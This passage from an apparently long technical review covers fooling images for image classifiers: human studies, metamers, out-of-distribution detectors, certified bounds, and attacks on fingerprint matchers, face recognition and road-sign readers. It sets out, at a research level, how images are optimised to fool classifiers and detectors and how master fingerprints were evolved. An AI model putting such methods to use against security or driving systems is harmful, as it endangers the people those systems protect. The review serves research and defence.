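Participants' agreement with AlexNet varied widely between images. In the "What is this?" task, most participants chose the network's label for only one image, which was labelled chain-link fence and looks like one. Other images had a feature that fits several categories, such as a colour or a curve. Agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images. On average, the network's label ranked tenth among the participants' answers.

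Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using such features to eliminate labels. To test this, they showed participants ten of the images with four labels for each. One image contains a glowing orange curve, which the network classified as "volcano" with over 99% confidence. The competing labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could also fit an orange glow. With alternatives like these, participants picked the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Another group, given three random alternatives, picked it 49.8% of the time.

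Firestone objected that the researchers had chosen the tempting labels by eye, so it was no surprise that other people found them tempting too. The researchers acknowledged this risk and did not claim that agreement would fall to chance with all 1,000 labels. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the features let people reject "penguin" but do not let them match the network in choosing "volcano" over "table lamp".

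The next experiment compared different images from the same category. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each category, and 100 people picked the one most like the category and the one least like it. New participants then chose between the network's label and three random ones. Their agreement with the network was far above the 25% expected by chance for the best images and significantly below it for the worst, although the network's confidence was equally high for both. In an earlier version of this comparison, agreement on "tile roof" fell from 75% to about 17% when the researchers switched images. If people and the network recognised tile roofs in the same way, agreement should have been similar for both images.

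Firestone replied that the 2019 paper had predicted a mixture of legible and illegible images, and that anyone who looks for the illegible ones will find them. This is a fair point about how often evolution produces each kind, but it does not explain why the network does not distinguish between them.

The mixture also appears without such a selection. *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), a short first version of the study, reported agreement ranging from 5% to 59% across ten CPPN images with ten labels to choose from. Participants also rated their confidence far below the network's 99.6%. That contrast is less informative than their choices because, as Zhou and Firestone pointed out, treating people's answers as votes and putting them through a softmax could also produce a high confidence.

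For images evolved against the MNIST digit classifier, participants agreed with its labels little more often than chance would predict. They agreed on 13.5% of the CPPN digits and 10.4% of the static ones, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels. Agreement across the two kinds of ImageNet image was 26%. The researchers attribute the small excess over chance on the CPPN digits largely to a habit of answering 0 or 1.

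They then made new static for ImageNet networks by gradient ascent from random pixels, continuing until AlexNet or ResNet-18 classified the image as the target with more than 99% confidence. Participants saw three such images with a label and five photographs, and had to find the matching one. They performed at chance for both networks and were not significantly above chance on any single image. Firestone called this the paper's most interesting contribution and accepted that performance was at chance. People had done better with evolved static, possibly because those images had small objects near the centre. Images described as "static" therefore differ in how much visible information they contain.

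### Images that fool ten networks

Low agreement between people and AlexNet is weak evidence about human vision unless other networks agree with AlexNet more than people do. GoogLeNet also labels most of the evolved images differently from AlexNet, and nobody concludes from this that the two networks work in fundamentally different ways. The reviewers raised this problem, and Dujmović and colleagues added an experiment to address it.

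The researchers searched 10,000 evolved images for ones that at least nine of ten networks labelled identically, with a median confidence of 92.61%. The networks ranged from AlexNet to the deeper ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. The researchers excluded images that looked like the target and kept 20. To find competing labels, they asked 20 people to suggest three names for each image, then chose ImageNet categories based on those suggestions.

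With random alternatives, a new group of participants agreed with the networks much more often than the 25% expected from guessing. With competing labels, they agreed less often than expected from guessing. Under these conditions, two randomly chosen networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, whereas a network and a person did so only about 10% of the time. People agreed with one another more often than with the networks.

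The 10% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's test of average agreement, in which participants averaged only about a third of a standard deviation below 25%. That suggests a figure slightly above 20%. The gap between networks and people is very large either way.

The selection widened this gap, because leaving out recognisable images removed the easiest matches, and labels based on people's own suggestions drew answers away from the network's choice. Even so, the experiment answers the objection about AlexNet's peculiarities. Ten networks can share a response to an image that people would describe differently, so fooling many networks does not make an image recognisable to people. Zhou and Firestone had conjectured the opposite, that if noise is visible, works on several networks and fools a system with human-level accuracy, it will tend to produce images that people find similar to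 the target.

### The limits of eyesight

The two groups also disagree about images in which people see nothing. Zhou and Firestone argued that people may miss some patterns because of the limits of their eyes rather than how they classify objects. A network receives exact pixel values, while a person views a screen with eyes that have limited sharpness and sensitivity to contrast. In some perturbed photographs, the changes are too small to alter any pixel on a monitor, so an experiment with these photographs cannot show how the brain would treat the pattern if it received it.

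Dujmović and colleagues gave two reasons why the limits of human eyesight cannot be the main explanation. The same evolutionary algorithm produced both legible and illegible images, and the network is unlikely to have relied on invisible details only in the illegible ones. Networks also make mistakes when an object has a different colour or is turned to an unusual angle, and anyone can see those changes.

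In the review, Firestone accepted this reply for the CPPN images but not for static. The evidence for Firestone's view comes from an earlier experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, who perturbed photographs using networks that included a model of the retina. When the photographs were shown for about 70 milliseconds, people became slightly more likely to make the intended mistake. Dujmović and colleagues note that human accuracy fell by less than 10%. The experiment also used photographs of real objects, so it does not show what people would see in static made for a network with a model retina.

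Both groups accept that some evolved images have visible features of the target category and others do not. Neither claims that people recognise most of the images spontaneously. They disagree about whether using some of the same features amounts to similar processing. People's agreement with the network when the alternative labels are random cannot decide this, because it would occur whether the two recognise objects in the same way or only respond to the same visual features, such as orange curves. The experiments with competing labels are more informative, and they favour Dujmović and colleagues, because people and networks respond to some of the same features but classify the images differently.

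### Images on which two models disagree

The results above depend heavily on the labels offered. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) let people reject every label, and compared several models with each other and with people.

A controversial stimulus is an image that two models classify differently, each with confidence. At least one of them must be wrong, whatever people see. To make an image that model A calls a 7 and model B calls a 3, the researchers started from noise and followed the gradient of a smoothed version of this score:

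min( p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) ).

Each model used a separate sigmoid for each digit, so it could assign low probabilities to all ten. Suppose model A gives an image 0.95 for "7" and 0.02 for "3", while model B gives it 0.90 for "3" and 0.10 for "7". The four terms are 0.95, 0.98 (1 − 0.02), 0.90 and 0.90 (1 − 0.10), and the image's score is the lowest of these, 0.90. The researchers kept images that scored at least 0.75.

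Thirty people rated 720 such images and 100 ordinary digits. For each image, they judged how likely each digit was to be present, from 0% to 100%, and could give zero to all ten.

When the search was for images that two standard discriminative networks would classify differently, the results were generally meaningless to people. One network classified an image as a 7 and the other classified it as a 3, but a person would not call it a digit. This also happened with a network trained on a varied set of non-digit images, so training on examples to reject was not enough to prevent it.

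The results changed when one of the two models was generative. The best generative model, analysis by synthesis, has a separate model for each digit and chooses the digit whose model gives the image the highest likelihood. Images designed to make it disagree with a discriminative network almost always looked like the digit it had chosen. The search had to produce something close to a real digit to get a high likelihood from this model. This supports Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion that generative models might be harder to fool, at least for handwritten digits.

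Golan and colleagues also correlated each model's scores with people's ratings across all the images. Analysis by synthesis had the highest correlation, but it predicted an individual's ratings less well than the other participants' average ratings did. On ordinary digits alone, the discriminative networks predicted people's ratings better.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 60 people and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Analysis by synthesis does not scale to such pictures, so they used a hybrid network, trained both to classify images and to give the training images a high likelihood. This network predicted people's ratings better than any other model, including a purely discriminative network of the same design. Its lead over networks trained to withstand perturbations came from the ordinary photographs, and was not significant on the controversial images alone. Both experiments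 used small images in ten categories, so they do not show whether the advantage would hold on ImageNet.

### Images that match inside a network

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from a photograph and looked for different images that produce nearly the same activations at a chosen layer of a network. They called these images model metamers, after the term in colour vision for physically different lights that look identical to people.

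The program records the photograph's activations at that layer, f(x). It then starts from noise and changes the pixels to minimise

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖,

where x′ is the new image. Each later layer depends only on the one before it, so a close match at one layer carries through to the output. The network therefore gives both images the same label with about the same confidence. If people cannot recognise x′ and the confidence is high, x′ is a fooling image, although the search copied its score from a photograph instead of pushing it as high as possible.

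Participants sorted the metamers into 16 familiar categories. For all ten standard networks in the first two experiments, recognition was worse for metamers made from later layers, and near chance for those from the last layers. Many of the last-layer images looked like noise, and participants' errors showed no reliable pattern. The networks therefore discard information that people need, and people cannot use the remaining information by itself.

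Changing how the networks were trained helped only in some cases. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained on repainted photographs to reduce the networks' reliance on texture. Training against perturbations made the metamers considerably more recognisable, but those from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Penalising rough textures during the search helped less.

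Feather and colleagues compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted perturbed images and fooling images about equally well, but people recognised the metamers of one far more easily than those of the other. A defence can therefore make fooling images harder to produce without bringing the network much closer to human vision.

The researchers also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The metamers that other networks failed to recognise were mostly the ones that people also failed to recognise, and the correlation was strong. Much of what a network treats as equivalent is therefore specific to that network. This is compatible with the 20 images that fooled ten networks but not people, because Dujmović and colleagues searched thousands of images for those 20 and removed the recognisable ones, whereas the correlation describes averages over metamers that were not selected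 this way. Even those 20 images were partly legible to people when the alternative labels were random.

The metamer test has limits. A program that copied its input unchanged would pass, because its only metamer would be the photograph itself. The search for metamers may also favour some kinds over others. And individual people might have peculiarities, as individual networks do, but testing for them in the same way would require access to the activity of the whole visual system. Feather and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because changes in training and design removed many of the networks' peculiarities.

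If the peculiarities belong to single networks, matching several networks at once should make metamers easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this with newer designs, switching to another network every ten steps. A group of four convolutional networks, including the recent ConvNeXt, produced recognisable metamers even at a late layer, but a group of four transformers did not. Transformers trained against perturbations produced natural-looking pictures that still scored low on recognisability. The study used other networks rather than people to judge recognisability, so the difference between convolutional networks and transformers may not hold for human observers.

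*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) instead measured people's own metamers. A program altered a photograph step by step by changing texture statistics taken from one layer of a ResNet-50 trained to resist perturbations. It adjusted the size of the change according to whether the participant could still tell the altered image from the original. People were less sensitive to changes in features from an early layer than from later ones, which Kamao and colleagues interpret as a weaker match between people and the network in early processing.

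Feather and colleagues had found the largest mismatch in the late layers, but they asked people to name the object. Kamao and colleagues asked whether two images looked different. A person can see that two pictures differ and still recognise a cat in both.

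## Attempts to prevent or detect false confidence

Nguyen and colleagues tried to make networks immune to fooling images. They added images that had fooled one network to the training set, labelled them as an extra "fooling image" category, and trained a new network. Then they ran a new evolutionary search against it.

### Retraining on fooling images

For MNIST, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune began with 6,000 CPPN images evolved against LeNet, about as many as the dataset has of each digit. They trained a second network with these images as an eleventh category, evolved new images against it, added 1,000 of those to the category, and trained a third network. They repeated this until they had fifteen networks. Half of the added images came from the last generation of a search and half from the first, so the category also contained patterns that had barely evolved.

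Images evolved against the original network had a median confidence of 99.99%. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports medians between 72.52% and 99.97% for the fourteen retrained networks, with no steady decline. The fourth network had the lowest median, but the fifth had a median of 97.55% and the fifteenth 99.15%.

Judged by validation error, these networks had learned the new category very well. The fifteenth misclassified about 97 of its 12,300 validation images (0.79%). Of those errors, 95 were on the 10,000 digits (0.95%), which leaves about two on the 2,300 fooling images that it had not seen in training. Yet the next search found new images that it classified as digits with near certainty.

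The two results are compatible because a validation set measures average performance on images from earlier searches, whereas a new search targets the new network's weakest points. Suppose a network gives high confidence to one CPPN pattern in a million. A test on 10,000 random patterns would include none of these 99% of the time. A search builds on each small gain in confidence, so it can find one long before trying a million patterns.

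Retraining worked better on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues added a 1,001st category of 9,000 CPPN images, about seven times the number of photographs in an ordinary category, because retraining without this imbalance had not prevented fooling. The retrained network was as accurate as the original on ordinary photographs, and the median confidence for newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%.

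To find out what the network had learned, Nguyen and colleagues showed it 70 recognisable CPPN pictures from Picbreeder. It labelled 45 of them (64%) as fooling images. It had therefore learned to recognise the style of CPPN pictures, whether or not they showed an object. They suspect that this style is easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits, which would explain why the same remedy failed on MNIST. The second search also used CPPNs, so the lower median confidence does not show how the network would respond to static or to images made by gradient ascent.

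### Combining several networks

Most images evolved against AlexNet get a different label from GoogLeNet, so averaging the confidence of several networks should help detect many of them. If AlexNet gives a label 99% confidence and two other networks give it almost none, the average is only about 33%.

That reasoning holds only if whoever makes the image has access to just one of the networks. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to maximise the average confidence of AlexNet, its close relative CaffeNet, and GoogLeNet. After 4,000 generations, the average was at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 categories, and the median over all categories was 65.2%. Three networks can average 90% only if each gives at least 70%, so the images for those 231 categories fooled all three.

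The median was lower than the 88.11% that the CPPN search had reached against AlexNet alone, although that search ran for 5,000 generations. Combining networks seems to make fooling images harder to find, but it did not make them impossible to find. It helps mainly against images made for a single network.

### Training on noise and on worst-case noise

Hein and colleagues left the list of categories unchanged and taught the network to be uncertain about noise. Their training loss has two parts:

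average cross-entropy on the training photographs + λ · average log confidence on noise images.

The first part of the loss rewards correct labels. The second part is lowest when the network spreads its probability evenly, which means 10% each for ten categories. The researchers set λ to 1, so half of each training batch was noise. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training photographs or drawing pixel values at random, then blurring the result and restoring its contrast.

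They call this method confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). Its weakness is that a network can learn low confidence on the noise images themselves while keeping high confidence on images nearby. A stronger version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), searches for those nearby images during training. For each noise image Z, it replaces the log confidence with

max log confidence(u), over all images u whose pixel values differ from those of Z by at most 0.3.

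The program approximates this maximum with 40 gradient steps, then adjusts the weights to lower the confidence on the image it found. The table shows mean confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers used a 200-step search for the row on optimised noise.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on noise (CEDA) | Training on worst-case noise (ACET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
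| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise optimised to fool the network | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs in other categories (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The CEDA network's confidence on noise was 10.0%, the lowest possible with ten categories, but a search within 0.3 of the same noise raised it to 98.5%. Testing on noise alone would therefore have missed the problem. Only ACET, which was trained against such a search, kept confidence low in both tests. Neither method reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs.

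The last row shows that training on noise left the network's confidence in unfamiliar photographs almost unchanged. Noise is easy to distinguish from photographs, so a network can learn to assign it low confidence without learning anything about unfamiliar objects.

ACET's protection against noise also depended on how the noise was generated. Hein and colleagues repeated their test with scaled and clipped noise on networks trained with ACET. Confidence was above 95% on none of these images for the MNIST and CIFAR-100 networks, on 3.4% for CIFAR-10, and on 50.2% for SVHN. The SVHN network's mean confidence on noise optimised by gradient search was only 10.1%. Scaling and clipping is a much cruder procedure, but it produces images outside the region on which the network was trained.

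### How to score a detector

A designer can leave the classifier's predictions unchanged and add an out-of-distribution detector, which scores each input and rejects those below a threshold. The simplest detector, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016, uses the classifier's own confidence as the score. Later detectors use the logits, the activations inside the network, or a comparison with the training examples.

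Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. If three familiar photographs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the familiar photograph scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random scores would give 50%, and a figure below 50% means that unfamiliar inputs usually score higher.

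The false positive rate depends on the threshold. By convention, researchers choose the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that it also accepts. If 200 of 1,000 unfamiliar photographs score above the threshold, the false positive rate is 20%.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still fail at its chosen threshold. If the threshold accepts the top-scoring 95% of familiar images, and every unfamiliar image scores just above it, the AUROC is 95% but the detector accepts all the unfamiliar images. The AUROC and the share of unfamiliar images accepted are also both measured on a fixed set of test images, so neither shows how high a score someone could reach by searching for a new image.

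### Training on unfamiliar photographs

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich published in 2019, applies the idea behind CEDA to photographs. The training set includes a large, varied collection of pictures from outside the classifier's categories, and the loss on these pictures is lowest when the classifier gives every category the same probability.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) tested outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, with 50 million small pictures from the web as outliers. Using confidence as the score, outlier exposure raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 photographs from 84.3% to 92.4%. In Hein and colleagues' experiments, training on noise rather than photographs had left the corresponding figure at about 85%.

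The method needs a suitable supply of outliers, and unsuitable images are hard to remove from a large collection. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images from the 50 million pictures, but the rest still included some images of CIFAR-10's categories. Training the network to be uncertain about those pictures works against training it to recognise the same objects.

### Benchmarks of unfamiliar photographs

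The OpenOOD benchmark standardises tests of how well methods detect unfamiliar data. In OpenOOD, unfamiliar data are "near" if they differ from the training data mainly in what they show, and "far" if they also differ in style or appearance. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is near, and handwritten digits and house numbers are far.

The softmax baseline performs poorly on ImageNet even when the unfamiliar images differ greatly from the training data. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that, with a ResNet-50, the baseline accepted as familiar an average of 51.45% of the photographs in three collections of such images, with an AUROC of 85.23%. OpenMax, the rejection method that Bendale and Boult proposed in 2015, accepted 34.31%.

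Errors in the test data can distort these comparisons. *In or Out?* (2023) found that more than half the pictures in some popular "unfamiliar" collections showed objects from the classifier's own categories. A detector lost points for correctly accepting such a picture. The paper introduced a cleaner test set, NINCO, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes as 5,879 photographs in 64 classes, each checked by hand to ensure it contains no ImageNet object.

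NINCO is difficult for some recent methods. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) compares an image's CLIP embedding with the names of the ImageNet categories and with a list of other words. It accepted 18.17% of a set of texture photographs but 60.90% of the images in NINCO.

Stronger classifiers give the best results. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) combined EVA02-L, a large transformer pretrained on additional data, with each of 21 detectors. The best combination for NINCO accepted 16.9% of its photographs and had an AUROC of 96.7%. This is much better than the softmax baseline with a ResNet-50, but the researchers chose the best detector for each test set after seeing the results, which makes the figures look slightly better than they should.

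They then built a harder test from labelling errors in ImageNet. Among the 50,000 validation photographs, they found 655 that show something outside the 1,000 categories, such as a fish called a Denison barb that was labelled "electric ray". The best detector for EVA02-L wrongly accepted 65.0% of these pictures. The best AUROC for EVA02-L was 84.2%, which gives a more favourable impression than the acceptance rate.

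Image-text models did somewhat better when given extra names to choose from. SigLIP2 accepted 51.3% of the unfamiliar objects when a language model supplied a list of close relatives of each ImageNet category, but only 6.0% when the list contained the objects' correct names. Its embeddings therefore contained the necessary information, and the list of names limited its performance. This remedy suits unfamiliar objects better than fooling images, because a list of neighbouring species does not include a name for a pattern that depicts nothing.

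A detector that works well on one set of photographs may do worse on another, even when nobody is trying to fool it. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, trained linear detectors on the internal features of classifiers. When they tested a detector on new pictures from the unfamiliar dataset it had trained on, the average AUROC was 98.91% for ImageNet classifiers and 94.51% for CIFAR-100 classifiers. On unfamiliar datasets it had not trained on, the averages fell to 91.65% and 74.70%. The CIFAR-100 result is worse than the 80.84% from a simple score that used no unfamiliar data.

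The detectors had partly learned to recognise a particular dataset, much as the retrained AlexNet had learned to recognise the CPPN style. Lee and Kang found no such loss when they followed the usual practice of adjusting only one constant on OpenOOD's designated validation set, so their result does not undermine ordinary benchmark scores.

### Searches aimed at the detector

Benchmarks like these use images collected without regard to the detector being tested. But someone who wants an image accepted can optimise it to raise the detector's score, just as Nguyen and colleagues optimised images to raise a classifier's confidence.

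A network that can distinguish synthetic noise from photographs can fail when the noise is altered slightly to raise its confidence. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on smoothed noise. Its confidence separated the noise from real photographs with an AUROC of 98.0%. After a search that changed each pixel value by at most 0.01 to raise the network's confidence, the AUROC fell to 0.7%, meaning that the noise almost always scored higher than the photographs. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC to 99.9% for the original noise but only to 1.5% for the altered noise.

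More elaborate detectors also fail under this kind of attack. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, attacked several on CIFAR-10, changing pixel values by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. When the attack raised the scores of unfamiliar images, the softmax baseline's AUROC fell to 3.76% and its false positive rate rose to 99.99%. A detector based on the distance to the boundaries between categories had an AUROC of only 17.86%.

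The detection method ROSS reduces the damage from attacks. It makes 25 copies of the input with random noise added, scores each copy, and takes the median, which a few extreme scores cannot change much. It also measures how much the scores vary, because unfamiliar images tend to have less stable scores, and gives a bonus to inputs whose scores are both high and stable. When ROSS was built on one standard score, its AUROC fell from 84.72% without an attack to 54.32% under the strongest one, and its false positive rate rose from 45.77% to 88.08%.

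An AUROC of 54% is far better than 4% but barely above chance. The 54% may also overstate ROSS's performance, because the attack in the main comparison followed the gradient of the underlying score rather than the gradient of ROSS's final output. A search that used the final output would be a more direct test.

Training a classifier to withstand small perturbations does not by itself prevent false confidence. *HALO* (2025) argues this using a toy example where inputs are points on a plane, with two regions for the familiar categories and two for outliers. It concludes that the network must be trained against attacks on both familiar data and outliers, because a stable label for familiar points does not limit confidence near the outliers.

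Many of the strongest detectors on photographs measure how far an image's internal features lie from the average features of the nearest category. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers and found that a detector of this kind worked best for six of them. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues made nearly blank images for DINOv3 which suggest that a search for fooling images could defeat these detectors too, although they did not test the images against a detector's threshold.

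### Guaranteed bounds near an image

A failed attack shows only that one search did not succeed. This matters especially for networks trained to be uncertain about outliers, because their output can become flat around such images. The gradient there is zero, so a gradient search never moves, and the network looks robust even if a high-confidence image lies just outside the flat region.

Meinke and colleagues therefore started their searches from several points and added a random search that uses only the network's scores. They found ACET and ATOM, a related method that trains on altered outliers, much less robust than earlier work had reported. When they retrained both methods for CIFAR-10, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 photographs under attack was 4.0% for ACET and 21.7% for ATOM. A year earlier, Bitterwolf and colleagues had measured 74.5% for ACET with the same limit on the size of the changes.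 The better attack may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies also used different networks and outliers, and Meinke and colleagues note that training with ACET gives inconsistent results.

Bitterwolf and colleagues wanted a figure that a cleverer attack could not lower. They used interval bound propagation, which follows a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value. Suppose two pixels both have the value 0.5, each may change by up to 0.1, and a unit computes 3x₁ − 2x₂. Its highest possible value uses the top of the first range and the bottom of the second:

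3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.0.

The unit's lowest possible value is 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = 0. The next layer takes the range 0 to 1.0 as input, and so on up to the logits. The final ranges may be wider than necessary because they ignore connections between units, but they include every value the network could reach.

The last step turns the ranges into a limit on confidence. If the calculation shows that no logit can exceed any other by more than d, then with ten categories the confidence is at most

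1 / (1 + 9 · exp(−d)).

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network, which has no category for apes, on a photograph of a chimpanzee. They proved that the network's confidence stays below 22.7% for every image whose pixel values differ from the photograph's by at most 0.01. A network trained with outlier exposure alone also had low confidence on the original photograph, but a search within the same limits found an altered version that made it overconfident.

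Their training method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), lowers this bound on the outliers. The table compares methods by how well confidence separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 photographs. During training, GOOD-100 applies the bound to all the outliers, and GOOD-80 only to the 80% for which a low bound is easiest to achieve.

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
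|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | none |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | none |
| GOOD-80 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD-100 | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

The true worst case lies between the last two columns, since an attack might have missed the worst inputs and the bound might be too cautious. For GOOD-100, the two columns differ by only half a percentage point. The guarantee does not reduce accuracy here, but it makes the network worse at detecting unaltered photographs. On SVHN, whose house numbers look quite unlike the outliers, the guaranteed AUROC was above 97% for all the test sets in the main comparison.

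After the same training, an MNIST classifier had a mean confidence of 27.1% on letters, which it had never seen, compared with 91.5% after ordinary training. The AUROC was 99.0%, but the guaranteed AUROC was only 3.3%, because the bound allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.3 and some letters already resemble digits.

GOOD requires fairly shallow networks, because the ranges become too wide after many layers. Meinke and colleagues avoided this limitation by applying the bound to a small separate detector. If the detector puts the probability that an image is familiar at q, and the classifier gives a category the probability p, the combined system gives it

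q · p + (1 − q) / K,

where K is the number of categories. Even if an attack drives p to 1, the result is low when q is low. With ten categories and a proof that q cannot exceed 0.2 near an image, the confidence there is at most 0.2 + 0.08, or 28%. The classifier itself can be as deep as the designer likes.

On nine types of animal from ImageNet, the design had an accuracy of 97.25%, slightly higher than ordinary training. Its AUROC for distinguishing photographs of flowers from the animals was 96.9% on the original pictures and 58.0% under attack, with a guaranteed minimum of 57.5%. The AUROC of outlier exposure fell to 0.2% under attack.

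Even with a guaranteed AUROC of 57.5%, every altered flower photograph could score above the lowest 5% of animal photographs, which is enough to pass the standard threshold. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no method they knew of, including their own, could give a useful bound on the false positive rate under attack.

The guarantee also covers only the immediate neighbourhood of a given image. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and a range of 0.01 either way covers 2% of each value's scale. The images near one picture make up at most 0.02^3072, or about 10^−5,219, of the space of possible images. Checking 50 million pictures instead of one changes the exponent by less than eight. An attacker who must alter a particular photograph invisibly has to stay inside such a neighbourhood, but an evolutionary search that starts from random patterns can change every pixel by any amount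 and keep whatever raises the score.

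## Fingerprint readers, road signs and other systems that act on a score

In their 2014 paper, Nguyen and colleagues predicted that people could exploit a network's false confidence wherever its label triggers an action. Someone might present static to a security system in place of a face, a fingerprint or a voice. A web page might rise in an image search because of a background pattern that visitors never notice. They thought driverless cars might be at risk too.

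Most of the evidence since then comes from tests on stored image files, which show that an image that can fool the system exists. In a few tests, researchers used printed objects, which have to keep working as the light, distance and viewing angle change. At least one accident has also involved a product on sale. Researchers have tested the image-search prediction only on stored files, in the caption searches through CLIP where nearly blank images outranked real photographs.

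### Fingerprints that match many people

The fingerprint sensor on a phone is often too small to capture a whole fingertip, so the phone stores several partial prints of each finger and unlocks if a new reading matches any of them. A partial print is less distinctive than a whole one, and every stored print gives a stranger another chance to match. Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *DeepMasterPrints*, searched for a single image that would match as many people's prints as possible.

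A generator trained on real fingerprints turned a list of 100 numbers into a picture of a print. An evolutionary algorithm varied the numbers, and VeriFinger, a commercial matching program, compared each picture with the stored prints. A picture's fitness was the number of people whose prints it matched.

A matcher's security level is its false match rate, the probability that it wrongly accepts two prints from different fingers as a match. The researchers tested the evolved images on 360 people whose prints the search had not used, with 12 partial prints for each person. At a false match rate of 0.1%, a stranger's ordinary print would match at most 12 × 0.1% = 1.2% of these people on average. The table compares this upper limit with the share of people that the evolved images matched. The search did not use the Bozorth3 and Innovatrics matchers.

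| False match rate | Ordinary print (at most) | VeriFinger | Bozorth3 | Innovatrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 12% | 76.7% | 31.4% | 25.3% |

Bontrager and colleagues consider 0.1% a realistic setting and 0.01% too inconvenient for most owners. At 0.1%, one image matched 81 of the 360 people on VeriFinger. The researchers estimate that on Bozorth3 the image was about 30 times as effective as an average print, but this compares the share of people matched with the error rate for a single pair of prints. The image had twelve chances to match each person, so the results on the two unfamiliar matchers show only that its advantage was at least two to three times at the looser settings. Another image, evolved with a generator trained on inked prints, matched 23.1% of people on Bozorth3 at the 0.1% setting but only 0.8%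 on Innovatrics.

The researchers only compared image files. They did not make an artificial finger or try to unlock a phone. Their images are also not fooling images in the strict sense, because they look like rather distorted fingerprints. When the researchers tested plain noise, the matchers found none of the ridge endings and forks they normally look for. Using static in place of a fingerprint, as imagined in 2014, would probably fail against matchers of this kind.

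In 2019, ultrasonic sensors in some Galaxy phones recognised three-dimensional patterns on certain silicone screen covers as the owner's fingerprint, according to Samsung's *Statement on Fingerprint Recognition Issue* (2019). The technology site SamMobile (2019) explained that when owners registered a finger with the cover on, the sensor recorded the cover's dots more than the finger. Anyone could then unlock the phone by pressing on the cover. Samsung told owners to remove the cover, delete their stored prints and register again, and promised a software update.

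Nobody had searched for this pattern. The fault arose when the phone stored the print, and the sensor later matched new dots to the stored ones. The case therefore resembles the single pixel that Malhotra and colleagues added to their training pictures more than it resembles an image evolved to fool an already trained network.

### Faces and voices

Tests on faces mostly use something that people still see as a face. *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier work in which people misled a face recognition system by wearing glasses with a printed pattern. That experiment took place in a laboratory and did not fully allow for changes in lighting, distance and angle. The wearer is still recognisable as a person, so the result resembles a perturbed image rather than an unrecognisable one.

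Sound provides a closer parallel to static. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) cite recordings that listeners could not understand but that devices interpreted as spoken commands. They say that how suspicious a short burst of unintelligible noise would seem to someone in the room depends on where the device is. If the device confirms a purchase aloud, the reply may give the attempt away anyway. The 2014 forecast was about a different attack, imitating a particular person's voice to pass a security check.

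### Logos and invented signs

Sitawarin and colleagues built a system for reading road signs. A detector finds circles in a video frame, a small convolutional network classifies each as one of 43 types of sign, and the program discards labels with low confidence. The network correctly classified 98.5% of test photographs of real signs.

The researchers then made two kinds of object that drivers would not take for road signs. Some were slightly altered versions of familiar logos. Others were plain coloured discs with a shape or words on them, such as a heart or "Hello, World!", and the search could fill the shape or words with any colours. The discs are closer to fooling images because they do not start from a picture of anything.

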